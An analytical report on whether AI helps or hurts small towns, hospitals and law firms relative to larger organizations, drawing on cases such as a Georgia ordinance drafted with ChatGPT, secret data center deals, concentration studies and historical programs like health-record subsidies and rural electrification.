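A Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance, and the city skipped a public hearing that state law requires, according to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026). Residents found out after a landowner asked to rezone and annex about 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. The city apologized, and the council later rescinded the ordinance. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) adds that the text referred to a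 zoning district the city reportedly doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognize one of the ordinance's water fees and called another a mistake.

A paid model with access to the city code might have avoided some of these errors. But Kingsland mainly lacked people to check the draft, and a staff lawyer would probably have noticed the missing hearing. Because of the episode, the city lost its ordinance and some of its residents' trust, but it did not obviously get worse terms from a developer, since it took the landowner's requests off its agenda.

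### Data center deals under nondisclosure agreements

In July 2026, the development authority of Effingham County, Georgia, which has 75,000 residents, signed a $20 billion data center deal with OpenAI. The Current GA (2026), a local news organization, reconstructed the negotiations from public records and interviews. For 15 years, OpenAI will pay the equivalent of half the normal property tax on its buildings and equipment, or about $870 million in total. That averages $58 million a year, while the county's largest taxpayer paid $7 million in 2025. The discount saves OpenAI roughly the same amount. The county gave up that money only if OpenAI would have come without the discount, which the county had no way to know.

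OpenAI was better informed than county officials, who had no part in its negotiations with the landowner and with Georgia Power, the electric utility. The head of the development authority was under a nondisclosure agreement until about a week before the vote. Three OpenAI delegates attended the meeting where the authority approved the deal, but no member of the public did. In the last days, OpenAI raised its promised community grants from $20 million to $80 million, though the signed agreement doesn't include them. The increase suggests that the company could have offered more from the start, although it may have been responding to growing opposition to data centers in the state.

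The Current GA does not report that either side used AI in the talks. OpenAI has access to better models than a county does, but the county struggled because it didn't know the company's alternatives or the terms of the company's power contract. An AI model could have checked the county's spreadsheets but could not have supplied those facts.

Such secrecy is common. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with a data center or a proposal for one. The Minnesota Star Tribune asked 12 cities with known data center proposals, and only four had never signed an NDA. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of seven major projects in the state and secrecy in the other three. The Frontier reports that some agreements in Oklahoma forbid officials to reveal even that discussions are taking place.

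Nondisclosure agreements make it hard for a town to learn what its neighbors got from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes how difficult it was to find contracts in which developers promise benefits to a community. AI could compare hundreds of these contracts in an afternoon if they were public. While they stay secret, a developer that has negotiated in ten counties keeps the advantage of knowing what the other counties got, however good the county's AI is.

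Developers also have advantages that don't depend on AI. In Coweta County, Georgia, a local company with a handful of employees was the public face of an 830-acre project. Its main backer, Prologis, one of the world's largest real estate companies, hid its role for months, according to DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026). Commissioners approved the rezoning three to two.

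Small communities have one strong advantage over developers, who usually need their vote to build. County officials have repeatedly refused to rezone land for a data center in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) reports, and Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people* describes a town that defeated a $900 million project. But a refusal does not always stop a project. Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a data center for OpenAI and Oracle, and construction began weeks later, according to Goldman's *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (2026).

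### Software vendors and the towns they study

Public evidence on software contracts is much scarcer. EPIC, an American privacy group, reviewed technology contracts in Maine and found that they placed few requirements on vendors. It mentions that towns like Lewiston have pledged nearly $70,000 a year. Governments with few lawyers have long ended up with weak terms like these, and vendors can get them without using AI.

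Bundled AI could make the problem worse. If a vendor adds AI to the software that holds a town's permits and tax records, then raises the price at renewal, the town must pay more or move all its records. The vendor's power comes from how hard it is to switch, with or without AI. ICMA's article on small governments recommends starting with AI tools in software the town already uses and avoiding large custom contracts. That is cheap at first, but it could leave the town more dependent on its vendor. There is little public data on what towns pay before and after such bundling.

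Vendors' use of AI to find customers is easier to document. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarizes an investigation of startups that collect records from thousands of public agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads. One of them, Starbridge, has raised $52 million. According to Jiao's *U.S. Cities AI Adoption Index* (2025), the company processes millions of documents a month, including board minutes and contracts. Two other startups, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 records requests a year.

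Some of these requests go to Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people. Its clerk, Kyle Rowe, handled budgets, vendor payments and tax disputes as well as records. Requests from SmartProcure rose from about one a year to one a quarter, and then other companies began sending them monthly or more often. Rowe said that answering them felt like unpaid opposition research at taxpayers' expense. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what commercial requests cost them.

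The companies clearly have more AI than Panton, and the town pays part of the cost of informing them. The effect on prices is uncertain. A vendor that knows what Panton pays and when its contract ends can offer a price just below the current one, even if it could afford to charge much less. But several vendors can buy the same information, and more bids may push the price down. The town would gain most if it could also see what other towns pay.

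### Records requests from everyone else

AI lets people write records requests with almost no effort, but the law still requires an office to answer within a deadline. In Chautauqua County, New York, requests had doubled from a year earlier to more than 600 by June 2026. One attorney was spending three or four days a week on them, and a legislative committee backed $105,982 for another paralegal, according to The Post-Journal's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). The county attorney blamed ChatGPT, but that was speculation.

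Firmer evidence comes from the federal government. Newsroom America cites David Cuillier, a University of Florida researcher, who concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July. Before 2025, the share was close to zero.

However, small offices had this problem before chatbots. Connecticut Public's *Western Massachusetts town clerk says local officials overwhelmed by 'predatory records requests'* (2022) describes how groups looking for voter fraud sent large, repetitive requests to clerks, including the one in Shutesbury, a town of about 1,700. That was in July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The increase is also uneven. Peters's *Drowning in AI tide* reports increases of only 6% and 7% at two British councils, both much larger than a town like Shutesbury. Counts of requests can understate the work, though. *New guidance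 to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the ICO, the British information regulator, says some AI requests misquote the law or need extensive clarification before staff can begin.

Records requests that burden a town office can help residents. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials knew about a huge proposed data center for a year before the public did, Fortune (2026) reports. Emails that the city released after an environmental group filed a records request confirmed this. The project later stalled over challenges to its environmental review. Fortune doesn't say that the group used AI, but AI makes such requests easier for residents without an organization behind them, which gives them some power over both the town and the developer.

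Some of the new restrictions could take that power away. Indiana now lets agencies charge requesters from other states, serve residents first and deny requests that look like data scraping. Transparency advocates worry that such rules will also hinder journalists. Transformer's reporter got Kingsland's chat history after sending over 120 local governments more than 150 requests, which a clerk could easily mistake for scraping.

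### Planning objections

English residents can now buy an AI-written objection to a building project. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, a service that charges £45 to check an application against planning policy and write letters and speeches. Objector's co-founder says it "levels the playing field" for people who cannot afford a planning consultant.

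Many objectors seem to rely on quantity instead. Peters reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails about a single housing application, apparently all written by AI. The emails included an error-filled 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement. Another resident accidentally submitted a whole ChatGPT conversation, in which the chatbot suggested objections about flooding and heritage that the resident had not raised.

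Planning officers are supposed to give a point the same weight whether one person makes it or a hundred do. But elected councillors often make the final decision on contested schemes, and RICS, a professional body for surveyors, says the number of objections carries significant political weight with them, so a campaign could succeed without good arguments. Neither Peters nor Longwall reports whether the objections changed a decision, so the established effect is extra work for planning staff, who have to read them all. Delay also costs the applicant money, which a local builder with one site can probably afford less than a national company with fifty.

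Stronger parties can use the same method. Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven in the names of neighbors who didn't exist. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* that d'Aponte received a conditional discharge and had to pay £85 plus a £26 surcharge. A penalty that small is unlikely to deter a company with a valuable site at stake.

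Ceredigion council in Wales changed its complaints policy because of AI-generated complaints (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Since 2024, the national Planning Inspectorate has asked people to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the facts. Longwall suggests extending that rule to ordinary applications and setting word limits.

### Grants

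A general chatbot might help a small town most by drafting grant applications, for instance when a federal grant opens with a three-week deadline and nobody on staff has the skills to apply. But ICMA's article gives no example of a town winning a grant this way. It also advises towns to judge AI by the time it saves, which will not show them whether they win more money.

Even if AI helps small towns win more grants, the gain could disappear once larger places use it too, because most grant programs have a fixed budget. Suppose a program makes 100 awards and gets 100 applications from small towns and 300 from larger places, all equally good. Small towns win 25 awards. If AI lets only the small towns double their applications, they win 40. If the larger places also double theirs, small towns go back to winning 25, even though everyone has done more work.

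### Records that would allow a test

News reports are a poor guide to how often this happens. Kingsland attracted attention because it handed over its entire chat history and because the ordinance failed. A clerk who uses a chatbot to catch a bad renewal clause has no reason to call a reporter, and neither does a town that overpays without noticing. The reports also lack a comparison, so nobody knows what Effingham County would have got with better AI, or with an experienced negotiator and no AI.

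Records of contract prices would be the most useful. For each software contract, a researcher would need the product, price, number of users, town's population, renewal terms and the date the vendor added AI. Comparing what large and small towns pay for the same product before and after that date would show whether bundling widened the difference. For developers' deals, a researcher would compare the tax discount per dollar of investment between large and small counties, and between counties that signed a nondisclosure agreement and those that didn't.

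Planning offices could publish the time to each decision, the number of objections and the result. Grant programs could publish applications and awards by population, since awards alone would not show whether small towns had started to apply. Albuquerque, a large city, already reports staff time on records requests by where the requests come from. The city reported that in one quarter, requests from outside the United States made up 10% of police records requests but took nearly 20% of the staff time.

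Researchers using these records would still need a fair comparison between towns with and without AI. A state that planned to give all its towns a shared AI tool could make that comparison possible by choosing at random which towns got it first. Companies such as Starbridge have already collected much of the data on contract prices, because they have spent years gathering towns' contracts to sell to vendors.

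## Market data on whether larger organizations pull away

Hospitals and law firms that keep losing money may have to close or sell, while a town that overpays for software will survive. If AI worsens the terms that small institutions get, larger organizations should eventually take market share from them. In the 2010s, American industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Since 2019 that link has been close to zero, and hospital closures and mergers have older causes. Concentration is easier to find among the vendors that supply hospitals with AI.

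### How economists measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest firm's market share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of every firm's market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose four hospitals treat 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a region's patients. The index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. If the two smallest hospitals merge, it rises to 3,400, although the largest hospital still has 40%. If the largest buys the smallest instead, it rises to 3,800.

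The result depends on how widely researchers define the market. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites research in which national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Both can happen if a national chain opens a branch in a town that had only one supplier. Patients mostly choose among nearby hospitals, so local figures matter more to them.

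The same study cites the economist Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. A firm may gain share by serving customers better. Economists therefore also look at markups, which compare a firm's price with the cost of producing one more unit.

### Large companies before generative AI

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses résumés to estimate the share of employees with AI skills at American public companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between companies, went with 19.5% higher sales and 18.1% higher employment. The link was much stronger among companies that were already large.

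The evidence that AI caused this growth is fairly good. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they invested. Growth was also faster at companies that could hire specialists more easily because they had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. The companies that invested grew mainly by introducing new products, and showed no sign of lower costs or higher productivity.

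The evidence on whole industries is weaker. The same increase in AI workers was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the largest firm's market share and about 120 points in the HHI. Neither estimate was significant at the usual 5% level once Babina and colleagues allowed for industries' size and wages. They also caution that industries that invested heavily in AI may have differed in other ways.

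Small institutions could hardly have grown in the same way. A rural hospital had little chance of hiring AI specialists in 2015, and it has few new products to sell. It also cannot easily expand beyond its county, whereas Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics* that hiring AI talent was associated with larger sales gains at companies that export. But the AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions from a company's own data, so the results are probably a better guide to the effects of an insurer's claims software than to those of a chatbot that any clinic can rent.

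### A link that faded after 2019

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, repeats the industry analysis with more recent data. It measures AI investment by the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that share.

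| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's market share | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The recent estimate for the largest firm's share is precise enough that another eight-point effect is very unlikely. The size of the earlier effect is uncertain because Babina and colleagues found a much smaller one for the same years. All these figures are correlations among public companies, so they leave out independent clinics and law partnerships.

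Markups kept rising with AI investment even after that investment was no longer linked to concentration. Large firms can therefore become more profitable without taking customers from smaller ones. Pricing software is one possible reason. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above competitive levels without any agreement between firms.

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, those firms use more of it and gain market share, but smaller firms also start to adopt it and win some of that share back.

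In a simplified example, one large firm sells 40 units and six small firms sell 10 each. AI lets any firm that adopts it sell 25% more, without taking sales from the others.

| Situation | Large firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 40.0% | 2,200 |
| Only the large firm uses AI | 45.5% | 2,562 |
| The large firm and three small firms use AI | 42.6% | 2,368 |
| Everyone uses AI | 40.0% | 2,200 |
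| Two small firms close and the rest use AI | 50.0% | 3,125 |

In the first four rows, the large firm's lead is temporary. The last row shows the danger for small institutions. If some close before they can adopt AI, later adoption by the others does not restore the original balance.

The model by Firooz and colleagues cannot capture this danger, because the number of firms that use AI or could adopt it is fixed and none of them closes. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put current use in the United States at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall from here. That forecast is fragile because the two figures are so close. The only choices about AI in the model are whether to adopt it and how much to buy, so we can learn little from it about small firms whose AI is worse.

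Research on two earlier changes in technology, cited by Firooz and colleagues, gives some independent support for a shift toward smaller firms. That research found that cheaper cloud computing favored large companies with a lot of data, while the advances behind today's language models helped smaller companies that had used little AI.

### Which companies become more productive

Larger firms seem to get more out of AI. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers European companies from 2019 to 2024. It estimates that AI raised sales per employee by 7.9% at firms with at least 250 employees and by 4.0% at those with 50 to 249. For smaller firms, the estimates were negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, the result is compatible with anything from a 13% loss to a 5% gain.

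To separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good companies to adopt it, the researchers matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate in place of the European firm's own. This helps, but they matched firms partly on innovation and management, which can raise productivity without AI. The survey question also covered "big data analytics," and much of the study period came before ChatGPT. The result is at best suggestive evidence about generative AI.

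For each additional percentage point of a firm's assets that it spent on training, the estimated gain from AI rose by 5.9 points, though one percentage point of assets is a lot to spend. This pattern agrees with the trials in which lawyers and caseworkers needed support to benefit from AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of organizations that use ChatGPT, similarly warns that larger firms' earlier adoption and better integration could widen differences even when everyone can get the same models.

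In a survey of American finance chiefs published by the Richmond Fed, the median company expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, while the average was $8.3 million. A few very large companies pull up the average, and their share of AI spending is even larger than their share of revenue. Average AI spending was 237 times the median, while average revenue was 76 times the median.

Even so, most of the largest companies have not rebuilt their operations around AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses companies' annual filings, in which false statements are illegal, to separate real use from publicity. In 2025, 11% of these companies had deeply integrated AI into their business, and another 10% used it to produce goods or services. In 2022, the two groups together made up 5%. Profits followed a J-curve, falling at first and then rising as companies moved toward deep adoption, but productivity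 did not differ. If large companies have only begun to reorganize, most of any effect on their smaller rivals may be yet to come. A hospital with no reserves would also find it harder to withstand the initial fall in profits.

Other results favor smaller firms. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) found in *AI and Productivity* that companies filed more patents after installing AI products, and that this effect was not concentrated among large companies. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between using non-generative AI and greater market power. It did find that markups grew faster at companies with more AI patents, especially in information technology. Developing AI therefore seems more likely to increase market power than using it.

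### New firms

AI could also reduce concentration by making it easier to start a business. The OECD argues that small teams can now do work that once required larger, highly skilled staffs. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) supports this with data on new businesses in small areas within cities. After ChatGPT came out, areas with more AI skills gained about five more new firms per quarter than other areas. Small firms accounted for the whole increase. About eight more of them started per quarter, while fewer large firms did.

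The researchers compared areas within the same city and quarter, which rules out many other explanations. A boom in industries that cluster in AI-skilled areas could still explain part of the result. The fall in large start-ups may mean that founders who would once have hired a big team now start with a small one. The number of new firms doesn't show how many will survive or take customers from established companies.

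This kind of entry is much more likely in law than in hospital care. A lawyer who leaves a large firm can open an office with a laptop and a few subscriptions. A new hospital needs a building, licenses and staff around the clock, so AI does little to help replace one that has closed.

### Hospitals and medical practices

Low payments and the cost of staffing were already closing rural hospitals long before generative AI, and independent medical practices were in decline too.

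Recent figures don't establish that hospital consolidation has sped up. In the 2024 hospital survey, Everson and colleagues found that 68.8% of hospitals belonged to systems. The share was about 71% in the next year's survey, but sampling error could explain the difference.

Hospitals with AI scribes are in better financial shape than those without, but the scribes are unlikely to be the main reason. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* reports a median operating margin of 0.9% at hospitals that had adopted a scribe and −1.7% at those that had not. It measured adoption in June 2025, but its financial data came from surveys up to 2023, before most hospitals could have had a scribe. Financially stronger hospitals, or the systems they belonged to, were therefore more likely to adopt one.

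These margins leave little room for further losses. Suppose an insurer responded to other hospitals' AI billing with rate cuts that reduced a non-adopter's revenue by 2%, as in the earlier example. If the non-adopter had a margin of −1.7% and its costs didn't change, its margin would fall to about −3.8%. AI could then speed up a closure that was already likely, even though it was a minor cause of the hospital's problems.

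AI could also help small practices stay independent. A cheap AI scribe that saves a doctor two hours of paperwork in the evening removes one reason to sell to a hospital system. But a practice might also sell to get better software. Practices that join a system often get its record software and AI tools, so system members would look more advanced even if AI had nothing to do with the merger.

Researchers could isolate AI's effect by comparing independent hospitals whose record-system vendors gave them AI tools early with similar hospitals that got them later, then counting how many in each group closed or joined a system. No study appears to have done this for closures or mergers. Generative AI became common in hospitals only in 2024 and 2025, and a hospital can lose money for years before it closes, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence that there will be none.

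### Law firms

The largest law firms are gaining revenue, while cheaper firms are gaining work. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 highest-earning American law firms rose by 13% in 2025. Billable hours rose by only 0.1% at the 50 of those firms with data on hours. Midsize firms' hours grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and about $600 at others.

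Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation in which AI helps cheaper firms but also raises prices at top firms. As cheaper firms improve, clients who care most about price move their work to them. The clients who stay with a top firm are less sensitive to price, so the firm can charge them more. A firm's average rate can also rise without any change in its prices. A firm that bills 100 hours at $1,200 and 100 at $800 averages $1,000 an hour. If it loses half of the $800 work, its average rises to $1,067.

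Firms under more price pressure may have more reason to adopt AI, and one piece of evidence fits this explanation. Among 41 large law firms, those ranked highest for AI integration by their junior lawyers earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for those ranked lowest. But the correlation is modest, and the sample has no solo practices or small-town firms.

The largest law firms were also pulling away before generative AI. Between 2010 and 2019, the top 100 firms' revenue grew by about 1.8% a year after inflation. Law firms' total revenue from business customers fell by about 0.8% a year between 2012 and 2019. The top firms' figures include foreign offices, so the two series are not fully comparable, but the gap was clearly widening.

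Differences between types of legal work don't suggest an effect from AI either. AI scores relatively well on patent and tax tasks, and large firms' hours in those fields have fallen since 2019, but much of that decline had already happened by 2022.

Small law firms rely more on individual clients than on corporate ones, and individuals are still paying for legal help. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12.1% above its 2010s trend, even as more people sued without a lawyer. Spending was already 8.9% above trend in 2022, so AI did not start the rise. Total spending doesn't show how small firms' share has changed.

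Law firms that merge or sell a stake to investors may cite the cost of AI as a reason. Such statements are weak evidence, because a firm that wanted the deal for other reasons still has an incentive to present it as an investment in technology. A better test would be whether small firms with little AI merge or close more often than similar firms that adopted it early.

### Dependence on a few vendors

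A small hospital can catch up with larger ones in AI while becoming more dependent on a vendor. In Everson and colleagues' survey, 52.3% of general hospitals used Epic's record system, 19.9% used Oracle's, 15.8% used Meditech's and 6.6% used CPSI/Evident's. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of about 3,400. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

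Epic's share is smaller in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption*, at 42.4%, because that study counts all 6,561 hospitals enrolled in Medicare, including specialized ones. By either count, one company's decisions affect what AI a large number of hospitals can easily use.

Most hospitals already get AI from the company that supplies their records system. Among those that used predictive models in 2024, 78% used models from that company, about half used models from other companies, and many used both.

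Hospitals on Epic can choose among outside scribes too. In June 2025, Epic's marketplace listed 12 scribe applications, but three (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of installations. Epic now competes with the companies in its marketplace. PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale* reports that Epic is making its own AI charting widely available inside its record system, which spares hospitals the work of integration.

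This kind of bundling can save buyers money and still weaken competition, because an outside scribe has to be enough better or cheaper to justify a separate contract, security review and connection. Epic also sets the terms for connecting outside products to its records. Sharp and colleagues describe software platforms as gatekeepers because their rules on access and data can expand or limit what other companies' agents can do. They note that open standards can reduce this power. The adoption figures do not show that Epic has used its position to raise prices or exclude rivals.

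A vendor could raise its prices more if leaving would cost its customers more. Suppose that switching record systems would cost a small hospital $1 million in data transfer, training and lost working time, and that it would use the new system for five years. Its current vendor could charge almost $200,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching made financial sense. If the hospital comes to rely on AI tools built into its current system, replacing them adds to the cost of switching. Like other fixed costs, switching costs burden small hospitals most, and these hospitals also have less power to negotiate a discount. Alberta's scribe avoided this dependence because it was separate from the record system, but physicians had to copy each note by hand.

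Switching is probably easiest for solo lawyers, because court decisions are public and a lawyer who changes research services can keep the firm's own files. A town that keeps its permits, tax bills and payroll with one vendor is closer to the hospital's position.

An OECD policy brief on AI markets stresses that users need to be able to switch to better products at low cost. Users also need rival vendors to switch to. According to *Competition in the age of AI*, AI start-ups attract plenty of investment, but large incumbents frequently buy them. If a hospital chooses a small vendor to avoid depending on a dominant one, the dominant vendor could buy the small one within a few years.

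## Historical precedents: how earlier technology gaps were closed

Small and rural institutions have fallen behind on technology before, and the US government has twice paid to help them catch up. Hospitals got subsidies and free advice for adopting electronic health records, and nearly all had them about ten years later. Farmers got low-interest loans for electricity through cooperatives, and most farms had power within 15 years. The farmers came to own part of the electricity supply, while the hospitals became customers of a few large vendors.

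### Subsidies for health records

In 2008, 9% of American hospitals had a basic electronic health record, according to *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Small practices and small remote hospitals were especially likely to lack one.

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors who put certified electronic health record software to "meaningful use." In 2012, the first stage of that standard required doctors to meet 15 core objectives, such as prescribing electronically, and five of ten optional ones. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* puts total payments at $21.8 billion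 for hospitals and $16.2 billion for office-based providers.

Most of this money depended on using the software in specified ways, which many small practices could not manage alone. ONC therefore spent about $720 million funding 60 local organizations to run Regional Extension Centers. Their staff visited practices, often every two weeks, and helped them choose software, reorganize their work and protect patients' data. ONC took the idea from agricultural extension, a public service that has sent advisers to American farmers for more than a century.

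*The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* reports that by June 2013 the centers had enrolled almost 134,000 primary care providers, 44% of the national total, at a cost of about $5,400 per provider. The centers reached 52% of rural primary care providers and 78% of critical access hospitals. Of all the enrolled providers, 86% were using electronic records and 48% had achieved meaningful use, but in small rural hospitals and clinics only 37% had achieved it. Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, who wrote the paper, worked for the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), and they had no comparison group to show how many providers would have done as well without help.

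### Whether the centers made a difference

American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016), which ONC commissioned, compared participating physicians with similar nonparticipants. Among physicians who did not have a system, 89% of participants and 58% of nonparticipants adopted one. By May 2014, 68% of participants had received a payment for meaningful use, compared with 12% of nonparticipants.

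These differences probably overstate the centers' effect. Physicians chose whether to enroll, and some who stayed away may have had no interest in electronic records. By 2009, before the centers existed, 35% of participants had already acquired their systems, compared with 21% of nonparticipants. The comparison of adoption rates excludes these early adopters, but they could account for part of the gap in payments. The centers also had reason to recruit physicians who were likely to succeed, because much of their own funding depended on providers' progress.

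Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain a 56-point gap. A 2012 government audit, cited in ONC's *Regional Extension Centers*, also found that Medicare providers who worked with a center were more than twice as likely to receive a payment. The centers very likely helped, but how much is uncertain.

The centers seem to have done much less for practices' bargaining power. In the American Institutes for Research survey, 22% of participants had difficulty negotiating a contract with a software vendor, the same share as among nonparticipants. Several centers tried to arrange group purchasing, but large vendors were reluctant to take part, and some offered better prices on the open market. One center chose its preferred vendors but never got past contract negotiations. Center staff also complained of misleading advertising and extra fees for essential functions.

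The subsidies may have weakened buyers' bargaining positions. A practice needed a working system in time to qualify for the payments, so it could not wait long for a better offer. In Rubinstein's model, being less able to wait weakens a bargainer. The deadline also led vendors to rush products to market, and some certified systems could not produce the reports that meaningful use required.

The centers' grants were all due to end by January 2016. Only 22 centers had found money to continue, and most practices were unwilling or unable to pay for the advice themselves. Public money had trained the centers' advisers to help small practices, but some left for the large hospitals, health systems and vendors those practices dealt with.

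### Nearly universal records, unequal use

ONC reports that the share of hospitals with a basic electronic health record rose from 16% in 2010 to 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. By 2024, more than 99% had certified systems. Kobus-McAllister's *ONC*, a trade-press summary of the agency's data, reports little difference in adoption by hospital size or location. Because 98% of hospitals took part in the incentive program, there is no good comparison group for estimating how much of the rise the program caused.

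Small hospitals still lagged in how they used their electronic records. *Smart Healthcare* cites federal data showing that 43% of hospitals routinely sent, received, found and integrated patients' information electronically in 2023. Small, rural and independent hospitals exchanged information less often than others. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* also describes persistent gaps in the more comprehensive functions.

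The incentives may be partly responsible because they rewarded hospitals and doctors for completing listed tasks rather than for better results. Critics called it a "check the box" program. *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* reports that progress on meaningful use stalled among providers who treat Medicaid patients, even though most practices had basic systems.

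Meanwhile, the market for hospital records software became more concentrated. Epic's share of hospitals rose from 28% in 2018 to 42% in 2024, according to Kaufman Hall's *Epic increases lead in EHR market*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* puts its share at 43.7% a year later, with much of the recent growth coming from smaller organizations. Some small hospitals join through Epic's Community Connect program, which spares them the cost of a separate installation. Leaving a vendor can be difficult. The research firm KLAS sampled customers of Oracle Health, Epic's largest rival, and 35% said they might leave or wanted to but could not.

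The subsidies were probably not the main cause of Epic's recent growth, which came after nearly every hospital had an electronic record system. Hospitals told KLAS they chose Epic partly to exchange data easily with others in their region, which favors a vendor that is already common there. But the subsidies went to buyers and did little to keep the market competitive once those buyers had chosen a system.

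### Loans and cooperatives for rural electricity

In 1930, about 85% of American non-farm homes had electricity, compared with fewer than 10% of farms. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) explains that private utilities expected to lose money in the countryside. A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in a rural area. Utilities also seem to have underestimated demand. In a Minnesota trial in the 1920s, farms used 50% more electricity than expected, although they had received their appliances free.

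President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, describe a typical project, which borrowed $230,000 for 25 years at about 3% interest to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. Monthly payments were $1,091, or about $1.36 per customer. At 5%, the rate on farm mortgages, they would have been about $1.68 per customer.

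Better engineering may have saved more money than cheap credit did. The REA's engineers doubled the distance between poles and simplified the hardware, which cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile. That saves $287,500 over 250 miles, more than six times the interest subsidy on a typical loan, which Kitchens and Fishback value at $43,389. Some of the engineering savings might have come eventually without the REA, but a group of farmers could hardly have redesigned a power line themselves.

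About 90% of the money went to cooperatives, nonprofit corporations owned by their customers. Many private utilities didn't apply because they thought the REA's price limits would make the projects unprofitable. A farmer could join a cooperative for $5 and risked nothing more, but private companies still sent people to farmers' meetings to raise fears about what would happen if the cooperative failed. REA officials worked with agricultural extension agents to explain the plan. The agency also wrote a model law for states to adopt, approved each cooperative's choice of managers, and trained its accountants.

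The cooperatives owned their lines but usually had to buy their electricity, which made up about 75% of their payments. The REA helped them negotiate and drafted standard contracts without clauses that could endanger their finances. If a cooperative could not get a wholesale price of about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the REA could lend it money to build its own generator. Only about 3.7% of the loans went to generating plants, but having an alternative to buying power probably helped even the cooperatives that never used it.

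### What electricity changed

By 1940, lines built with REA loans connected more than 956,000 farms, and the number of farms with electricity had more than doubled in five years. By 1950, over 90% of farms had it.

Kitchens and Fishback measured the loans' effects by comparing changes across 1,377 mostly rural counties that received different amounts of money per farm, allowing for earlier conditions, distance from the power grid and other government programs. The average loan of $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars, raised the value of output per farm by about 5%. Output per farm still fell by about 5% during the Depression, but would have fallen by about 10% without the loans. The loans also supported land values, but generally had small effects outside farming.

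Counties that later received more REA money had not grown differently in the 1920s from otherwise similar counties. This makes it less likely that the agency simply chose places that were already doing well. The loans also cost taxpayers little. At the end of 1942, only 0.7% of borrowers were behind on principal payments.

The effects of early access to electricity lasted for decades. Lewis and Severnini used the distance to newly built power plants to compare counties that got electricity earlier or later. By 2000, the early counties had 15% more people than similar counties that got it later, although practically every farm had had electricity since about 1960. The study covers electricity from any supplier, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cooperatives. But it shows that a delay can do lasting harm even if everyone eventually gets the same technology. The equivalent would be a small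 hospital that adopts AI late and never regains the patients or staff it lost in the meantime.

### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

| Remedy | What it supplied | Main obstacle | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for health records | Money | The cost of buying and installing software | Unequal use and dependence on vendors |
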